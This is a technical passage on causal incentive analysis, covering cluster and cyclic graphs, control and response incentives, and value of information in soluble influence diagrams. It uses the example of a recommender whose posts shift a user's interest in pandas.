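In the cluster graphs of Anand and colleagues (2023), each node stands for a group of variables, and the graph specifies how the groups affect each other but not what happens inside them. Assaad and colleagues note that these graphs must be acyclic. A user's preferences therefore can't form one cluster if the posts stay outside it, because an adaptive recommender chooses posts based on earlier preferences and those posts affect later ones.

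Cluster graphs also help explain the error with Alice's menu. If a cluster contains both of her preferences, an assistant that knows the cluster knows both, and the menu would add nothing. The separation in the merged graph is therefore correct. The error was to treat the assistant as knowing both preferences when Alice had told it only one of them.

Bongers and colleagues (2021) study causal models with cycles. Assaad and colleagues say that cycles in summary graphs mean something different, because they appear only when someone simplifies an acyclic graph. In a cyclic model, all the equations hold at the same time, as they might for a system that has settled. Suppose that a feed's share of panda posts, $a$, always matches the user's interest in pandas, $p$, and that interest settles at $p = 0.2 + 0.6a$. The only solution is $p = a = 0.5$. Fixing the feed to show only panda posts ($a = 1$)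 would raise interest to 0.8.

This model has a unique solution and clear intervention effects, but the incentive criteria still don't apply to it. The definition of a control incentive requires holding fixed what the agent has observed while considering what would follow from a different decision. In the cyclic model, the agent observes $p$ when choosing the feed, and a different feed would change $p$. An analyst can't hold the observation at 0.5 and also set $p$ to the 0.8 that a different feed would produce, because the observation and the result are the same variable at the same time.

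The published proofs also need an acyclic graph, because they involve calculating each variable from its parents in order. The response criterion uses ordinary d-separation, which would need a replacement. Assaad and colleagues mention σ-separation, a generalisation for cyclic graphs, but using it in the response criterion would require a new proof. The result that no variable can have both incentives for the same decision would also need a new proof, because the existing one rules this out by showing that it would create a cycle.

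### What researchers have proved for several decisions

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* gives the most complete result on value of information for several decisions. It extends the single-decision test for useless observations by applying it to each decision and deleting the arrow from any observation found useless. One deletion can make another possible, so the procedure repeats until no more arrows can be deleted. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result. The paper proves that an arrow from a chance variable survives if and only if the observation has positive value in some model with that graph.

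The theorem applies only to soluble diagrams, whose decisions can be ordered so that an agent can find the best rule for each one without knowing the rules it used for earlier ones. A diagram is always soluble if the agent remembers all its past observations and decisions, but may not be if the agent forgets some of them. In Holtman's two-post session, for example, the recommender might forget its first post and get no signal before the second. If its first rule was to show a panda, everyone who remains is a panda fan and should see another panda, but if the rule was to show a cat, the users who remain should see another cat. The best second rule depends on the first, so the diagram isn't soluble.

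The three-round recommender is soluble if it remembers its earlier signals and posts. Without a memory, it is soluble if it can read the user's current preferences exactly, but not if it gets only a noisy signal. If the readings are exact, old preferences add no useful information, so the procedure deletes any arrows from remembered preferences to later posts. With noisy signals those arrows stay, because an old signal can still help the recommender interpret a new one. Deleting the arrows that fail the test safely simplifies a diagram of this kind without merging any preferences.

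Carey defines four versions each of control and response incentives. The strongest requires the incentive under every policy for the other decisions, and the second strongest requires it under every policy that is optimal for the whole problem. Both appeared in the panda example. The third requires the incentive under at least one optimal policy, and the weakest requires it under at least one policy of any kind. Each version implies the weaker ones. The single-decision graphical test is exact for the weakest version, so it can rule out all four but can't establish the other three.

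Combining this with the rule for merged preferences gives a stronger result for "no" verdicts. If a modeller merges only preferences, keeps every arrow, and finds no directed path from a decision through the merged node to a counted reward, then the detailed diagram has no such path through any of the preferences. Carey's result then rules out all four versions of the control incentive on each preference. This holds even if the merged graph has a cycle, because the merged graph serves only to show which paths exist in the detailed one.

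A "yes" has no comparable guarantee, and merging later decisions into the rest of the diagram makes it less reliable. One reason is that Everitt, Fox and colleagues adopt the condition from *Discovering Agents* that no other mechanism adapts to the intervention, and a violation may not be visible in a before-and-after diagram. Suppose the first panda post is the decision and the second is left out. The arrow from the user's opinion to total clicks then contains the recommender's policy for the second post. That policy determined whether the change of opinion was worth 0.24 clicks or nothing, but the diagram is the same in both cases. The analyst therefore has to state the assumed later policy and check that the operator won't retrain it.
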